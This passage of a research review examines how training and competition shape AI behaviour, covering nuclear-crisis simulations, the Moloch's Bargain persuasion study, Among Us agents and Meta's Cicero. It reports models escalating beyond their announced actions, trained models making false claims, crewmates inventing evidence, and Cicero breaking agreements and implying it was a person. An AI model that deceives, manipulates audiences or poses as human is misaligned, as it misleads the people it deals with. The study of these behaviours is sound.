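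Gemini cooperated in 92.5 per cent of its moves in this tournament, so it had no general motive to beat others, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call it ruthless and Claude forgiving. It may have been better at following the instruction to maximise its score. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the short matches could have been a mistake rather than kindness. In one explanation, it cited the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, then cooperated to build trust in case it continued. The models were small, are now well out of date, and played each of the main tournaments only once.

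In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) measured both the predictions and the conduct of larger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model first predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it would do and secretly chose its actual action. The options ranged from surrender, scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000.

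Claude and GPT-5.2 were about equally good at anticipating their opponents, with average prediction errors of 85 and 97 points. But in games without a deadline, Claude typically peaked at around 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, while GPT-5.2 typically went no higher than 175 and lost every game. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear.

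GPT-5.2's restraint disappeared in games with a deadline, where its typical maximum rose to 900 and it won three quarters of the games. Its opponents had come to expect restraint, and some predicted it again just before a large attack. The restraint was therefore not a stable motive, although the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that the models may treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that their training makes escalation easier to learn than surrender. The models may also have been portraying the leaders described in the prompt, since it gave one of the two countries leaders with a high tolerance for risk.

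Neither study changed how any model was trained, so the differences cannot be attributed to either route. All these models learned from human text and then went through their developers' post-training. The results show that models can be about equally good at predicting opponents and still treat them differently.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the training instead. They had two 8-billion-parameter language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between the two, and El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of these simulated people preferred.

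A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what these people thought of the messages. This gave it practice at reading an audience, so it roughly tests whether such practice makes a model more deceptive. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each problem.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, choices and thoughts | Llama before | Llama, choices only | Llama, choices and thoughts |
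|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| False claims on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

All the problems became more common except Llama's false claims on social media, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Some of the large relative increases started from low rates. Qwen's false claims on social media nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, and its misleading sales pitches increased by about half, or five more in every thousand pitches. Qwen's pitches hardly became more persuasive. Llama's pitches did improve, and people who compared those from before and after training preferred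 the later ones 56 per cent of the time.

Training models to predict the audience's thoughts had no consistent effect. It led to more problems than training on choices alone in six of the ten comparisons, fewer in three and the same number in one. El and Zou did not report how well the models learned to predict those thoughts, so this is weak evidence either way.

The experiment tests the effect of rewarding a model for pleasing an audience, which is closer to ordinary post-training with human raters than to the selection route. It does not meet the definition of that route because the simulated audience never adapted to the model and the rival message came from the model itself, though it is often relevant to worries about competition.

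It is also unclear whether the models acquired a motive to deceive. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The model may have learned only that specific details sell, without detecting that this one had no basis. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only in the three tasks used in training. If the persona account is right, the behavior might spread to other tasks. Testing the trained models as ordinary assistants could show whether it does.

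### Lying for a good cause in Among Us

Rewarding a model for changing others' minds can teach it to lie, even to its own team. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates try to complete tasks while a hidden imposter kills them one by one. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect.

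A reward for winning arrives too late to show which remarks were useful. The researchers therefore asked every crewmate after each message whom it would vote for, and rewarded the crewmate who had just spoken with

*r* = *B*(after) − *B*(before),

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the real imposter. If three crewmates suspect the imposter with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a message raises these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the speaker earns 0.5. The imposter received the opposite reward, so it gained by drawing suspicion away from itself. The crewmates also practised predicting who the imposter was, with the right answer supplied.

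With this training, crewmates won twice as often as those that had learned only from a reward for winning. Most of the improvement came from practice at prediction, and the reward for speaking added a little more. Both sides then trained against earlier versions of each other, which fits the selection route. The crewmates still won slightly more than half their games, and imposters learned to accuse someone else when they came under suspicion.

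The crewmates also lied, often inventing evidence and saying whatever was most convincing, even though they all wanted to find the imposter. Their reward depended on whether others reached the right conclusion, not on whether the reasons were true. Rivalry was therefore not the only source of the deception, which could also appear in a purely cooperative task with the same reward.

Competition also did not create all of these habits. The untrained model sometimes deflected blame in a similar way to the imposter, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to imitation of earlier speakers. The trained models coped with new room layouts and different numbers of players, but the researchers did not test whether the models lied outside the game, where they thought such lying could be dangerous.

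### Who was responsible for Cicero's lies?

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined the two routes in a way that makes some of its behavior easier to trace. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can break any promise. According to Sarkar and colleagues, Cicero learned from human games how moves relate to conversation, and used reinforcement learning to choose better moves. A representation of its intended moves linked its planning to its messages, but reinforcement learning did not shape the messages directly.

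Meta tried to make Cicero honest, but the survey *AI Deception* (2023) argues that Meta failed, citing records of Cicero's games with people. As France, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. As Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. After a ten-minute outage, it implied to a human player that it was a person with a girlfriend.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently beat its opponents through strategy, but it had difficulty with deception and persuasion. This finding does not contradict the previous one, because a player can say false things without being good at deceiving people.

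Cicero's design suggests that its lies had different sources. The girlfriend excuse probably came from imitation, since human players make such excuses and it would not help a planner choose where to send armies. The attack on Russia is easier to explain by planning, since a move that broke the agreement could still be the best one available. Cicero may not have been lying when it made that agreement, because its plan could have changed later. Nobody tested whether Cicero broke promises outside Diplomacy, and it had little opportunity to because it was built only for that game.

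### How self-interested agents came to cooperate

Training against adapting opponents can also produce cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using no human text and rewarding each network only for its own score. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the other lost 1.

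Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a simple player that cooperated with a fixed, random probability for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks were not told which kind of partner they had, but they could remember all 100 rounds of a game. Weis and colleagues explain the result in four steps.

1. Because its partners vary so much, a network learns to work out from their moves how they play, and to switch to the best reply during the game.
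2. This makes it open to extortion, because a partner can behave in a way that makes unfair cooperation the best reply.
3. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more.
4. Training strengthens this extra cooperation because it brings both of them higher scores.

The payoffs show how extortion works. In this game, a player that cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, with a partner that cooperates in a share *y*, earns on average 2*y* − *x* per round. Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. Over a long game *y* = 0.6*x*, so the partner earns

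2 × 0.6*x* − *x* = 0.2*x*.

The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.2 points per round. The extorter then earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. But if the partner also makes its cooperation depend on what the extorter does, the extorter has a reason to cooperate more. If both always cooperate, each earns 1.

The researchers tested the steps separately. They first trained a network only against the simple players, and it learned to find the best reply within a game. They then froze that network and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. Finally, they paired two extorters, and both became more cooperative. With a second learning algorithm, the extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

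Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed the simple players from training. It also disappeared when they gave each network its partner's type, probably because the network no longer needed to learn to adapt during a game. These comparisons are good evidence that variety among partners and uncertainty about them mattered, at least in this game.

The result counts against the idea that selection among adapting agents always produces rivalry, but it does not show that the networks cared about their partners. During training, they tended to defect against simple players that, unlike tit-for-tat, did not reciprocate. A network that cooperates only with partners who can punish defection is behaving as a selfish agent should. In the house sale, such a network would have no reason to agree to the June move if it would never meet the buyer again.

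### Why it is hard to credit a route

Most of this evidence is limited because language models usually go through several kinds of training, researchers seldom test game-playing agents outside their game, and few studies measure theory of mind and motives in the same system.

| Study | Did training involve adapting opponents? | Closest measure of mind reading | Widest test of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
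| Tice and colleagues | No | None | New situations in the same question format |
| El and Zou | No | None reported | New items in the same tasks |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Yes | Identifying the imposter | New layouts and numbers of players |
| Weis and colleagues | Yes | Adapting to a partner's strategy | Various partners in the same game |
| Payne | Not during the study | Predicting the opponent's next action | Seven crisis scenarios |

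The first problem is less serious where researchers compared versions of the same system. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical post-training, so any differences between them must come from pretraining or its interaction with post-training. El and Zou compared each model before and after the extra training. Even so, the effect of reward may depend on what the model had already read. A model that has read about thousands of dishonest salesmen may learn to mislead customers sooner than one that has read about none.

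The second problem makes it hard to call any of the observed behaviour a motive. Hide-and-seek agents and Weis and colleagues' networks cannot attempt most other tasks. Language models can, so it is easier to test whether what they learn from competition carries over. Tests should also vary the instructions, because a model that lies after being told to win may only be following instructions.

Because of the third problem, a difference in behavior could reflect a difference in ability. A seller that never exploits a buyer's mistake may be kind, or may not have noticed the mistake. None of these studies tested its systems on false-belief tasks with true-belief controls and then observed how they acted when the same beliefs affected the outcome.

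Tice and colleagues have released their models, which makes a better experiment possible. Researchers could take the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI and the one pretrained only on ordinary text, and train copies of each in three ways: against rivals in zero-sum games, with varied partners in games where both can gain, and on the same games against opponents that never adapt. They could then test every copy's understanding of beliefs, and have it sell a house to a buyer whose mistake it had correctly identified. If copies with the same pretraining treated the buyer differently after different games, competition would have changed their motives. If the differences followed the pretraining text instead, pretraining would matter more than the games.
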